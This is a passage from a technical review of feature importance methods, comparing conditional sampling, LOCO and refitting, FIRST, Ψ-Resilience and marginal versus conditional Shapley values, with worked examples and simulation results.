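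The choice of knockoffs matters most for categorical features. In a simulation by Blesch and colleagues, two of four features had ten categories each. With sequential knockoffs and 2,000 rows, the test detected the relevant categorical feature about 90% of the time. Even with 7,000 rows, it detected that feature only about 70% of the time with deep knockoffs and about 50% with Gaussian ones. The false positive rate stayed near 5% for all three. Gaussian and deep knockoffs did surprisingly well with yes/no features, although they produce values other than yes and no.

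Several of these tests favour the method under study. Chamma and colleagues' simulated features were Gaussian, as residual shuffling requires. The ten-feature benchmark, where Gaussian-score shuffling came close to the correct conditional values, has a Gaussian copula by design. Neither test shows what happens when the assumptions fail.

In *LUCID*, Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026) used harder cases to compare seven ways of replacing a feature's values, including ordinary permutation, residual shuffling with and without Gaussian scores, subgroups and adversarial forests. Their team includes two of the researchers who proposed Gaussian-score shuffling. DR-BART, a Bayesian method that estimates the full conditional distribution with sums of trees, was the most consistently accurate in simulations with known answers.

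Wang and colleagues scored individual rows, which is a stricter test than scoring a whole dataset. Suppose the model's prediction is $x_1$, and the residuals of $x_1$ have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one half of the data and 0.3 in the other. The true scores are 0.02 and 0.18. Residual shuffling mixes the two halves and gives 0.06 and 0.14. Both pairs average 0.10, so the overall score is correct even though both halves' scores are wrong. An analyst who wants only one number per feature may not need the sampler that takes more computation.

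### Why a duplicated feature scores near zero

Even a perfect sampler gives a conditional score of zero to a feature that the others determine completely, such as the exact copies described earlier, however well that feature predicts the outcome. Chamma and colleagues attribute this to the score's definition, not their procedure, and suggest removing such duplicates before the analysis.

Two features can both score zero without being copies of each other. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) describe a case where $x_1 = x_2^2$ and the outcome depends only on $x_1$. Because $x_2$ determines $x_1$, neither feature adds information about the outcome once the other is known. Both therefore score zero, although together they contain everything that can be known about the outcome.

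Real data can come close to this. For the round diamonds in the study by Blesch and colleagues, weight in carats is roughly length × width × depth × 0.0061. Permutation importance was high for weight and all three dimensions. The conditional measures gave high scores to weight, colour and clarity, but not to the dimensions, even though a diamond's price depends heavily on its size.

A zero can also come from the loss function. Ewald and colleagues describe a feature that affects how much the outcome varies but not its average. Under squared loss, the best possible model ignores this feature, so every score based on replacing its values is zero. In *Relative Feature Importance*, König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) add that a model may have failed to learn the relationship. A zero conditional score therefore gives some support for leaving a feature out of this model, but it isn't evidence that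 the feature and the outcome are unrelated.

### Conditioning on a chosen set of features

*Relative feature importance* lets an analyst choose which variables to condition on. It draws the new value from $P(X_j \mid X_G)$, where $G$ is any set of variables. When $G$ is empty, this is permutation importance, and when $G$ contains all the other features, it is conditional importance. For example, Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to know whether a particular set of other biomarkers could replace one that is expensive to measure.

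The set may include variables that the model never used. König and colleagues simulated three features and a hidden common cause $C$, which influences $x_2$ and $x_3$. The outcome is $x_1 + x_2 + C$ plus noise. They then fitted a linear regression without $C$. The scores below follow from the design of the simulation.

| Feature | Fitted coefficient | Connection to the outcome | Permutation importance | Importance relative to $C$ |
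|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.00 | Direct effect | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $x_2$ | 1.17 | Direct effect and through $C$ | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| $x_3$ | 0.67 | Only through $C$ | 1.1 | 0 |

The last column shows that the model relies on $x_3$ only as a stand-in for $C$. An auditor could use the same comparison to see how much of a feature's importance comes from its connection to age or sex.

If $G$ omits some features, the replacement values no longer preserve the relationship with those features, so the altered rows can again fall outside the support. König and colleagues accept this in some cases, because an analyst concerned about safety may want to know how the model behaves on such rows.

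### Scoring groups of features

Duplicated features can also share one score. Wang and colleagues draw replacement values jointly for all the features in a group, given the features outside it. Temperature and season, for example, may each have a low conditional score because each predicts the other, even though their score as a pair is high.

For exact copies, a group score also solves the problem of undetermined predictions. The models $(1+c)x_1 - c\,x_2$ from the earlier example all predict $x_1$ when the features are equal, and a joint draw keeps them equal. The pair's score is therefore $2\sigma^2$ for every $c$, although the separate permutation scores had no upper limit. But the group score doesn't divide the credit between the two features, and someone has to choose the groups.

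### Disentangled importance

Du and colleagues want a score for each feature that doesn't vanish when features share information. They transform the features into new, independent variables and compute the importance of each, which is easy because independent variables can be shuffled freely. They then assign this importance to the original features according to how strongly each one changes with each new variable.

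For standardised Gaussian features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the transformation is $Z = \Sigma^{-1/2}X$, and feature $l$ receives

$$\phi_{X_l} = \sum_j \big(\Sigma^{1/2}\big)_{jl}^2\,\phi_{Z_j}.$$

Suppose two such features have a correlation of 0.9 and the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise. The features explain a variance of 1, of which this formula assigns 0.595 to $x_1$ and 0.405 to $x_2$. Their intrinsic importances are 0.19 and 0. The disentangled score for $x_2$ is high because $x_2$ shares much of the predictive information in $x_1$, even though it has no effect on the outcome and adds no predictive information beyond $x_1$. Du and colleagues warn against using the score to choose a small set of features.

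The score also depends on the transformation. As the correlation approaches 1, the formula gives each feature half of the explained variance. But in an example with exact copies, Du and colleagues use the shared value as one new variable and noise as the other, which gives each copy all of the explained variance. They describe their method as a family of scores and ask analysts to report the settings that define the transformation.

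Borgonovo and colleagues tried to get a similar result by making only short moves from real rows and measuring how steeply the prediction changes. In the ten-feature benchmark, one such index gave the correlated pair the same importance as the independent features with equal coefficients. Its values depend on how finely the analyst divides each feature's range. When two features are exact copies, even a short move leaves the diagonal, and the measured slope is $1 + c$, which the data don't determine.

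### When the model of the features is too weak or too flexible

Conditional methods need a model of the features. Hooker and colleagues make this point in the subtitle of their paper, writing that variable importance "requires at least one more model". Fitting that model with a different learner gives different scores.

The earlier example, with two standardised features correlated at 0.9 and an outcome equal to $x_1$ plus noise, shows the effect on residual shuffling. The outcome model is perfect in every row of the table, and only the model that predicts $x_1$ from $x_2$ changes.

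| Model that predicts $x_1$ from $x_2$ | Score for $x_1$ |
|---|---|
| Predicts the mean everywhere | 2.00 |
| Uses half the correct slope | 0.79 |
| Correct | 0.38 |
| Overfits, so residuals are half their proper size | 0.095 |
| Memorises every row | 0 |

If the model is too weak, some of the predictable variation stays in the residuals, and in the extreme case the method is the same as ordinary permutation. An overly flexible model leaves almost nothing to shuffle, so every feature looks unimportant.

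Chamma and colleagues observed both problems when they varied the depth of the forest that predicts each feature. With trees of depth one or two, too many irrelevant features tested as important. With deeper trees, the test became too conservative. They chose the depth by cross-validation. Wang and colleagues fit the sampler on four fifths of the data and compute scores on the rest, to guard against the sampler memorising rows.

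The diamond results may reflect a sampler that is too weak. If length, width and depth determine a stone's weight almost exactly, weight should have a low conditional score too, yet its score was among the highest. Sequential knockoffs predict weight with a linear model, which can't reproduce a product of three measurements, so the score probably includes some redundant information as if it were new. However, that product only approximately determines weight, and the other conditional measures also gave weight a high score.

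For irrelevant features, conditional importance has some protection against errors in the outcome model or the sampler. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the score approaches zero if either one becomes accurate. If the outcome model does not use the feature, replacing the feature's values does not change the predictions. If the sampler is correct, the altered rows have the same distribution as the real ones, outcome included, so any model has the same expected loss on both. LOCO lacks this protection because the errors of its two models have to cancel.

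A relevant feature's score depends on the sampler. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that features are often related to each other more simply than to the outcome, especially when they all come from one measuring device. Rows without a recorded outcome can also help fit the sampler. Paillard and colleagues identify the sampler as the main source of error in theory, but conclude from their experiments that it wasn't the limiting factor in practice.

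Wang and colleagues proved that if the loss is bounded, the score's error shrinks as fast as the error in the estimated distribution. The bound on the loss matters for models that extrapolate wildly, because if 1% of the draws land where the prediction is off by 100, they alone add about 100 to the mean squared error. The linear regression on the Boston data was such a model, so the knockoff score of 54 for the large-lot share could come from a small fraction of unrealistic draws.

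## Refitting without the feature, and estimating importance without a model

Conditional importance requires a model of the features, and a poor one can still produce off-support points. An analyst can avoid scoring on artificial rows by fitting a second prediction model that can't use the feature and comparing its loss with the original model's. A few methods estimate importance without fitting any prediction model.

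### Three refitting procedures

Hooker and colleagues compare three ways to get the second model:

- *LOCO* deletes column $j$ and runs the learner again.
- *Permute-and-relearn* shuffles column $j$ in the training data and runs the learner on the shuffled rows.
- *Condition-and-relearn* replaces column $j$ with draws from its distribution given the other features, then runs the learner on the new rows.

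In all three, the analyst computes both models' losses on real rows and subtracts the original model's loss from the second model's.

None of these procedures scores a model away from its own training distribution. The original model predicts only for real rows, and so does the LOCO model, which trained on the same rows without column $j$. In condition-and-relearn, the new training rows have the same joint distribution of features as the real ones. In permute-and-relearn, the second model trains on shuffled rows, many of which may be impossible, but the shuffled rows also cover the real combinations. If two features lie close to a diagonal, for example, the shuffled rows fill the whole square, including the area around the diagonal, though more thinly there than the real rows do. The second model learns from the impossible rows, but they aren't used to score it.

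The table shows the score each procedure gives $x_1$ in the earlier example, where $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$ and the two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The scores assume perfect learning under squared loss.

| Procedure | Second model trains on | Rows used for the second loss | Score for $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | No second model | Shuffled | 2.00 |
| Conditional importance | No second model | Redrawn given $x_2$ | 0.38 |
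| LOCO | Real rows without $x_1$ | Real | 0.19 |
| Permute-and-relearn | Shuffled rows | Real | 0.19 |
| Condition-and-relearn | Rows redrawn given $x_2$ | Real | 0.19 |

The three refitting scores are equal because the second model can do no better than predict $0.9x_2$, whichever way it loses access to $x_1$.

### Why LOCO gives half the conditional score

Under squared loss, the conditional importance of feature $j$ for the best possible predictor is $2\psi_j$, because the random replacement value adds its own variance. LOCO involves no random draw, so its score is $\psi_j$.

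If the analyst averages the predictions over $m$ draws before computing the loss, the conditional score becomes $(1 + 1/m)\,\psi_j$. This is twice the LOCO score with one draw and 1.01 times the LOCO score with 100.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an early version of the paper by Hooker and colleagues, gives formulas only for linear models. In those formulas, the conditional score and both relearning scores are twice the LOCO score. The final version repeats the formulas but adds a general theorem that sets all four scores equal.

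The two results contradict each other, and each is partly wrong. The general theorem is correct for LOCO and the relearning scores. It would also be correct for a conditional score that averages over many draws, but the paper defines that score with a single draw, which doubles it. The linear formulas have the right ratio between conditional importance and LOCO, but they shouldn't double the relearning scores. The paper's proof shows that the relearned model approaches the model without the feature, so their scores must approach each other too. Du and colleagues avoid the mismatch by defining conditional importance with a factor of one half.

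The factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect rankings, but it matters for comparing values from different methods. It also depends on the loss. For a Gaussian feature in a noise-free linear model, the factor under absolute error is $\sqrt{2}$.

### What refitting changes in practice

Hooker and colleagues computed the conditional score and the three refitting scores for their ten-feature benchmark, using ten simulated datasets of 200 rows. Apart from random variation, all four gave the same ranking for random forests, neural networks and linear regression. The rankings agreed much better than those from permutation importance, but the benchmark is an easy test, with a linear function and very little noise.

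As expected, $x_1$ and $x_2$ lost importance when they were strongly correlated. Hooker and colleagues suggest checking for this by removing features in pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, dropping either feature alone raises the lowest possible risk by 0.017, but dropping both raises it by 0.315.

Hooker and colleagues also compared Breiman's out-of-bag permutation importance with permute-and-relearn on real data, using a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. The two methods ranked many features similarly, but temperature ranked high under out-of-bag importance and quite low under permute-and-relearn. They warn that an analyst who selected features by out-of-bag scores might have kept temperature instead of the year, and that this could have harmed later analysis.

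Temperature probably ranks low because it is redundant. The dataset also has a "feels-like" temperature, the month and the season, so a refitted forest can recover most of what the temperature column contained. The low rank therefore doesn't mean that people cycle as much in the cold. In the daily rental data that Ewald and colleagues analysed, temperature still ranked in the top six under LOCO. The two scores would differ for redundant features even if every prediction were correct, so their disagreement doesn't prove that the forest extrapolated badly.

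Refitting can also make useless features look important. Hooker and colleagues added noise features to a version of their benchmark, each correlated at 0.7 with one of the original ten features. Given those ten, the noise features contained no information about the outcome, so a test at the 5% level should have found them important in about 5% of datasets. When the second forest was trained on shuffled versions of the noise features, the rate was well above 5% in many settings, especially when many had been added. When draws from the true conditional distribution or Gaussian knockoffs replaced the shuffled versions, the rate stayed near 5%.

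A probable reason is that noisy stand-ins help a forest even when they would not help the best possible predictor. Each split considers a random subset of the features, and a subset full of stand-ins offers better splits than one full of shuffled columns. The forest trained on shuffled columns then has a higher excess risk, which looks like importance. According to Hooker and colleagues, deleting the features causes the same problem. They call condition-and-relearn "essentially the gold standard", but it requires a refit and a model of the features.

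LOCO needs one refit per feature, which takes a long time with slow learners. In simulations by Reyero Lobo and colleagues with gradient boosting, LOCO was much slower than a conditional method that fitted only a penalised linear model for each feature. LOCO also failed to give irrelevant features a score of zero. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports that conditional scores for an important feature varied less than LOCO scores, although both estimate the total Sobol index. LOCO's main advantage is that it needs no model of the features, so errors in such a model can't affect its scores.

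### Intrinsic importance and the rate it requires

LOCO scores come from fitted models, but they can estimate a quantity that no learner defines. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, which a journal published in 2023, built a statistical theory around this idea. They start from any measure $V(f, P)$ of how well a function $f$ predicts in a population $P$, such as $R^2$ or classification accuracy. The intrinsic importance of a group of features $s$ is

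$$\psi_s = V(f^*, P) - V(f^*_{-s}, P),$$

where $f^*_{-s}$ is the best predictor that ignores the group. This value can't be negative, because the predictor with all the features could always ignore some of them. Under $R^2$, it is the earlier $\psi_j$ divided by the variance of the outcome.

To estimate the importance of group $s$, the analyst fits one flexible model with all the features and another without the group, measures how well each predicts, and takes the difference. Williamson and colleagues also derive confidence intervals and a test for zero importance.

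Estimators that depend on flexible models often need a correction for the models' errors. Williamson and colleagues show that theirs doesn't, because $f^*$ is already the best predictor, so a small deviation from it has only a second-order effect. Under squared loss, the excess risk is the mean squared distance between the fitted model and $f^*$:

$$R(f) - R(f^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - f^*(X))^2\big].$$

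If predictions are typically off by 0.1, the risk rises by only 0.01.

The theory requires this distance (before squaring) to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of rows. The excess risk then shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate at which the sampling noise shrinks. In a large enough dataset, the learner's error is therefore negligible compared with the noise, and the confidence interval only has to cover the noise. The basic version of the theory also limits how complex the fitted models can be. Fitting the models on some rows and evaluating them on others, in rotation, removes the limit on complexity but not the required rate.

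Paillard and colleagues doubt that flexible learners meet this condition. They expect random forests to converge about as slowly as large neural networks, whose typical rate with $d$ features is slower than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. Even a rate of $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ would be faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only with a single feature.

As a rough illustration of the effect on confidence intervals, suppose the distance to $f^*$ is exactly $n^{-1/22}$, the rate for 20 features, and the sampling noise is $n^{-1/2}$. Going from 10,000 to a million rows reduces the noise from 0.01 to 0.001, but the excess risk (the squared distance) falls only from 0.43 to 0.28. The interval becomes ten times narrower, but its centre may still be far from the true value.

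The true error may be smaller, since real relationships are often simpler and the two models' excess risks can partly cancel, but neither is guaranteed. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that, for squared loss, LOCO converges to its population target if both fitted models converge to their best possible versions.

The choice of learner therefore still affects the estimate, even though the definition of intrinsic importance doesn't involve a learner. A team using a forest and a team using a network can get different estimates of intrinsic importance from the same data. Both are estimating the same quantity, so the difference is an error that better models can reduce. Scoring an ensemble is one way to reduce it, and Paillard and colleagues found that this also helped with TabICL, a pretrained model for tables.

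### FIRST: comparing rows that nearly match

Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, estimate the same kind of importance without fitting a regression. Their method, FIRST, compares the outcomes of similar rows. For feature $j$, the core calculation has four steps:

1. For each row, find the row most similar to it in every feature except $j$. Take half the squared difference between their outcomes, and average over all rows.
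2. Do the same using similarity in all the features, including $j$. The result estimates the noise variance.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, and replace a negative result with zero.
4. Divide by the variance of the outcome minus the noise variance.

Let $m(i)$ be the nearest row to row $i$ in all features, and $m_{-j}(i)$ the nearest when we ignore feature $j$. The result of the third step, before replacing negative values, is

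$$\hat\psi_j = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - y_{m_{-j}(i)}\big)^2 - \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - y_{m(i)}\big)^2.$$

Half the squared difference between two independent outcomes equals their variance on average. Suppose houses that match in everything except possibly the garage typically differ in price by 20 (in thousands of dollars), while houses that also match in the garage differ by 8. Half the squared difference is then 200 for the first group and 32 for the second, so the garage accounts for a variance of 168.

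Every outcome in this calculation comes from a real row, so FIRST never needs a prediction at an impossible combination of feature values. Huang and Joseph added the noise correction to an earlier nearest-neighbour estimator. In a test with 10,000 noisy rows, the earlier estimator's scores were consistently too high, while the corrected estimator's were accurate.

Nearest neighbours work badly when there are many features, because the nearest row may be far away. With 1,000 rows spread evenly over a unit cube, a smaller cube that holds one row on average has sides of 0.03 in two dimensions, 0.50 in ten and 0.93 in a hundred. In ten dimensions, houses matched as similar could differ by a large part of each feature's range, and these differences would affect the scores for the wrong features.

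Huang and Joseph cite a convergence rate for the noise-free estimator that doesn't depend on the number of features, but acknowledge that distances become uninformative in high dimensions. The rate looks optimistic, because the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks at about $n^{-1/k}$ with $k$ matched features. For a smooth function, the resulting error in the variance shrinks at about $n^{-2/k}$, which is slower than $n^{-1/2}$ when $k$ is above four. Subtracting the noise estimate removes some of this error, because that estimate also relies on imperfect matches.

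FIRST therefore selects features before scoring them. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the feature that most increases the estimated explained variance, until no addition increases it. It then scores the selected features, drops any that score zero, and repeats this until every remaining score is positive.

This selection also changes what the scores mean. In Huang and Joseph's example, the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, and an unused feature $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_2$. Relative to all three features, the importance of $x_2$ is 0.095, because $x_3$ can replace most of it. After $x_3$ is removed, the importance of $x_2$ is 0.5, the same as that of $x_1$. Huang and Joseph prefer 0.5, since an unused feature then has no effect on the scores of the used ones. But someone deciding whether to stop measuring $x_2$ while still collecting $x_3$ would need the score of 0.095.

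### How FIRST compares with its rivals

Huang and Joseph tested FIRST on three simulated functions, with 1,000 noisy rows and several levels of correlation, and used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare its feature ranking with the true one. FIRST usually agreed best with the true ranking, though an additive spline model and a forest with built-in feature selection sometimes did better. On a ten-feature version of the Friedman function, those two methods took about 6 and 30 times as long as FIRST. The estimator by Williamson and colleagues, with random forests as the learner, was also much slower and tended to give irrelevant features positive scores.

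The comparison with Williamson and colleagues' estimator isn't entirely fair. Huang and Joseph defined the true importance relative to only the features in the function, which is the quantity FIRST is designed to estimate. Williamson and colleagues' estimator estimates importance relative to all the features, and the two quantities differ when the features are correlated.

The results with many irrelevant features are more striking. The Friedman function in these tests depended on only five features.

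| Features in the data | Correlation | Kendall's $\tau$ | Exactly the right five selected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 100% | 9 s |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 100% | 207 s |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 67% | 5 s |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 58% | 361 s |

The correlation here is strongest between neighbouring features in the list and weakens with distance. The selection step handles irrelevant features, but the tests don't show how well FIRST would perform if fifty features mattered, since it would then have to match rows on all of them.

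Huang and Joseph checked on real data whether a random forest predicts as well with only the features FIRST selects as with all of them. For the Boston housing data, FIRST typically kept 8 of the 13 features, and the forest's test error rose by 2%. For a dataset of meat measurements, it kept about 4 of 100 features, and the error fell by 7%. These results support the selection but don't test the individual scores, because their true values are unknown.

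FIRST doesn't need a regression learner, but the analyst still has to choose a distance. Recording floor area in square feet instead of square metres makes differences in area almost eleven times as large, so they dominate the matching unless the software rescales the features. A random forest wouldn't be affected, because its splits depend only on the order of the values. In Huang and Joseph's simulations, every feature was uniform between 0 and 1, so this problem couldn't arise. Categories such as an animal's sex also need a numerical distance, and no choice is obviously right.

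Parr and colleagues also work directly from the data, but they measure how much a feature changes the outcome when the others stay fixed. Their method estimates this effect by comparing rows with similar values of the other features, then averages the size of the resulting curve. For $y = x_1^2 + x_2 + 100$ with both features between 0 and 3, the areas under the two curves are 9 and 4.5, so $x_1$ gets two thirds of the total impact. Unlike LOCO, this score doesn't fall to zero just because another feature contains the same information. But if two features are exact copies, one never varies while the other stays fixed, so the data can't separate their effects.

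### Ψ-Resilience: scoring each feature alone

Another way to avoid matching rows on many features is to look at one feature at a time. Galiş, Onchiş and Real Jurado (2026), in *Ψ-Resilience*, do this for classification. For two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, their method works as follows:

1. Estimate a smooth curve for the feature's distribution within each class.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two curves. Its peaks show where the feature separates the classes.
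3. Measure how far each peak rises above the dip that separates it from a higher peak. Half of this height is the peak's resilience.
4. Subtract a threshold, by default 3% of the difference curve's range, so that small bumps count as zero. The largest remaining value is the feature's score.

With more than two classes, the method adds the scores for all pairs of classes. A density is a quantity per unit of the feature, so the scores depend on the feature's units unless the analyst standardises the features.

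Galiş and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 rows and 30 features, ten of which mattered. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking and the true ranking. The *F*-score is a standard statistic that compares a feature's average across classes. SHAP, permutation importance and LOCO all used boosted trees.

| Method | Three classes | Five classes | Six classes |
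|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ-Resilience | 0.748 | 0.818 | 0.806 |
| *F*-score | 0.737 | 0.821 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.819 | 0.811 | 0.808 |
| Permutation importance | 0.810 | 0.803 | 0.811 |
| LOCO | 0.806 | 0.514 | 0.572 |

Ψ-Resilience was less accurate than SHAP with three classes and about as accurate with five or six. It took half a second in the six-class test, compared with 33 seconds for LOCO. But the much simpler *F*-score did almost equally well in every column, so these results give little reason to prefer the new method. The default simulation also suits both Ψ-Resilience and the *F*-score, because each class's score was a weighted sum of the features, without interactions.

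LOCO's low correlations with five and six classes are weak evidence about refitting in general. Galiş and colleagues suspect that the refits were unstable, but they also computed the loss on the training rows. Boosted trees can fit those rows closely with or without a given feature, so the loss can stay low even when the removed feature was informative.

On seven real datasets, the Spearman correlation between Ψ-Resilience and SHAP ranged from 0.645 to 0.964. The two methods often rank features similarly, but both rankings could still be wrong.

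### What one-feature scores miss

Galiş and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully capture features that matter only through interactions. The exclusive-or function is the extreme case. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent coin flips, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Outcome | Share of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
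| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

Half of the rows with outcome 0 have $x_1 = 1$, and so do half of the rows with outcome 1. Because the two distributions of $x_1$ are identical, its Ψ-Resilience is zero in the population, as are its *F*-score and any other score that uses only $x_1$ and the outcome. The same holds for $x_2$, although the two features together determine the outcome completely. The method by Parr and colleagues also misses this dependence, because raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the outcome in half of the rows and lowers it in the other half, so the average effect is zero.

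Intrinsic importance does detect both features. With both, the best predictor makes no errors. If either feature is removed, the best predictor can only predict 0.5, which gives a squared loss of 0.25, so each feature has an importance of 0.25. LOCO finds this value if the learner can represent the interaction. A linear regression without a product term predicts 0.5 everywhere with or without $x_1$, so the LOCO score of $x_1$ is zero.

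FIRST's core calculation also gives the right answer here. Rows that match only in $x_2$ have different outcomes half the time, which gives an average of 0.25, while rows that match in both features always have the same outcome. But its selection step starts with each feature alone, and neither explains any variance by itself. Chance differences in the sample therefore determine whether FIRST scores the pair.

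## When evaluating a model away from the data is justified

Conditional sampling and refitting both try to avoid scoring a model on combinations that the data never contain. Some researchers think this discards useful information. A fitted model gives a prediction for every input, so its prediction for a flat with five rooms and one radiator is a fact about the model even if no such flat exists, and an auditor may want to report it. Other researchers reply that predictions nobody will ever ask for shouldn't affect an explanation. Molnar and colleagues think extrapolation is a problem when the goal is to study a model's behaviour on realistic data, but can be the right choice when the goal is to study its sensitivity outside the data.

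### Two ways to leave a feature out

Most of this dispute has been about Shapley values. To compute one, an analyst needs a *value function* $v(S)$, which gives the model's prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The model still requires a number for every input, so the analyst has to fill in the missing features and average over the results. There are two common ways to do this:

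$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The marginal version draws the missing features independently of the known ones, as shuffling does, while the conditional version draws them given the known ones. Researchers also call these versions *off-manifold* and *on-manifold*, where the data manifold is the region where the data lie, roughly the support. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

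Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the simplest case of disagreement. Suppose $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $x_2$ is an exact copy, and the model predicts $x_1$. For a row with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between the features. With two features, the Shapley value of $x_2$ is

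$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\big].$$

Under marginal sampling, $x_1$ is drawn independently of $x_2$, so $v(\{2\})$ is 0.5, both brackets are zero, and $x_1$ gets all the credit. Under conditional sampling, knowing $x_2$ determines $x_1$, so $v(\{2\})$ is 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.25, half of the total. The table also includes two other models that make the same predictions whenever the features are equal.

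| Model | Marginal, $x_1$ | Marginal, $x_2$ | Conditional, $x_1$ | Conditional, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional values in the first row credit a feature that the model ignores, so someone who wants to understand the model would object to them. Someone who wants to understand the data would object to the marginal columns, because they give three different explanations for models that make the same predictions on every real case. Chen and colleagues call the marginal values "true to the model" and the conditional values "true to the data", and argue that the choice depends on the application.

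Conditional importance is zero for both copies of a duplicated feature, but conditional Shapley values are not, because they also count the orders in which a copy comes first and adds new information.

### The causal case for independent sampling

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling by separating a feature in the world from the number that somebody enters into a program. An applicant's real income and age are related, perhaps through a common cause. But a clerk can type a different income into the bank's software and leave the age field alone. In the notation of causal inference, this is an intervention, $do(X_S = x_S)$, and it doesn't change the distribution of the other inputs. Therefore

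$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big],$$

which is the marginal value function. Observing a high income is different, because it also suggests that the applicant is older. The argument requires no knowledge of how income and age affect each other in the world, only that the program's inputs determine its output.

The SHAP software's creators had defined Shapley values with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded instead that the marginal version was the right quantity, and that trying to improve it with better conditional estimates was a mistake.

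Their experiments add little to the argument. They compared both kinds of Shapley value for linear models, taking a feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean as the correct answer. The marginal values had smaller errors, but for a linear model the marginal Shapley value is that product by definition.

### The case against predictions nobody will ask for

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that two models with identical predictions on all possible data should get the same explanation. Conditional values guarantee this, but marginal values don't, as the table shows. With marginal values, someone can therefore alter a model's off-support behaviour to make its explanation misleading without changing its ordinary predictions.

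They also give cases where marginal Shapley values seem plainly wrong. In one simulation, each row has 20 noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In 1% of the rows, the first five readings come from the opposite value, which makes these rows outliers. A forest trained to detect outliers classified every row correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest Shapley values to the first five features. With marginal sampling, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional sampling failed far less often.

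The errors arise because marginal sampling mixes readings from different rows, which creates new outliers. A row is an outlier here because its features don't fit together, so a method that breaks the relationships between features everywhere is poorly suited to explaining outliers, even if marginal values accurately describe how the forest responds to the mixed rows.

Marginal sampling can also distort Shapley values averaged over a dataset, which should show how much of a model's accuracy each feature provides. In one example, severe disease led to both intensive treatment and higher mortality, while treatment slightly lowered mortality at any given severity. A decision tree learned this pattern exactly, yet treatment had a negative marginal score, as if the tree would be more accurate without it. Marginal sampling gave too much weight to rare combinations such as mild disease with intensive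 treatment. Frye and colleagues also found a large negative score in real data, for a neural network that predicts the age of abalone (a sea snail) from four weights, three lengths and one other feature. The conditional scores were positive in both cases.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate. The obvious estimate of $v(S)$ averages the predictions for all rows that match the known features. With continuous features, each value may appear in only one row, so any single feature identifies the row. Every feature then gets the same credit, whatever the model does. Frye and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the first model's output from an incomplete row. On held-out abalone data, the second model's mean squared error was 0.020, compared with 0.065 for marginal sampling.

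*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the second model fits its training data perfectly, it reproduces the flawed average over matching rows. Frye and colleagues chose the second model's settings on held-out data, which should limit this problem, but the explanation still depends on how well another learner works.

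Yeh and colleagues also show that conditional values are unaffected by changes to the model at impossible points, but can still change greatly if the model changes where data are rare. If a row has an unusual value, conditioning on that value puts all the draws in a sparse region, where the model may be unreliable.

### Compromises and what they give up

Yeh and colleagues propose multiplying the prediction by the density of the data at the same point. With $x'$ as a reference row that supplies the missing values, their value function is

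$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{-S})\;p(x_S, x'_{-S}).$$

Predictions in empty regions then have almost no effect. This is provably the only value function that satisfies certain conditions, including symmetry between interchangeable features and a limit on the effect of changes in sparse regions. It also takes less time to prepare. On a set of images from 50 categories, training a model to estimate the density took 74 seconds, while training the second prediction model that conditional values require took 2,976 seconds.

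The drawback is that the scores no longer explain the prediction alone. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an example with two independent standard Gaussian features and the model $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density is proportional to $e^{-x_1^2/2}e^{-x_2^2/2}$, so the product of the model and the density depends only on $x_2$. The method therefore assigns no importance to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses.

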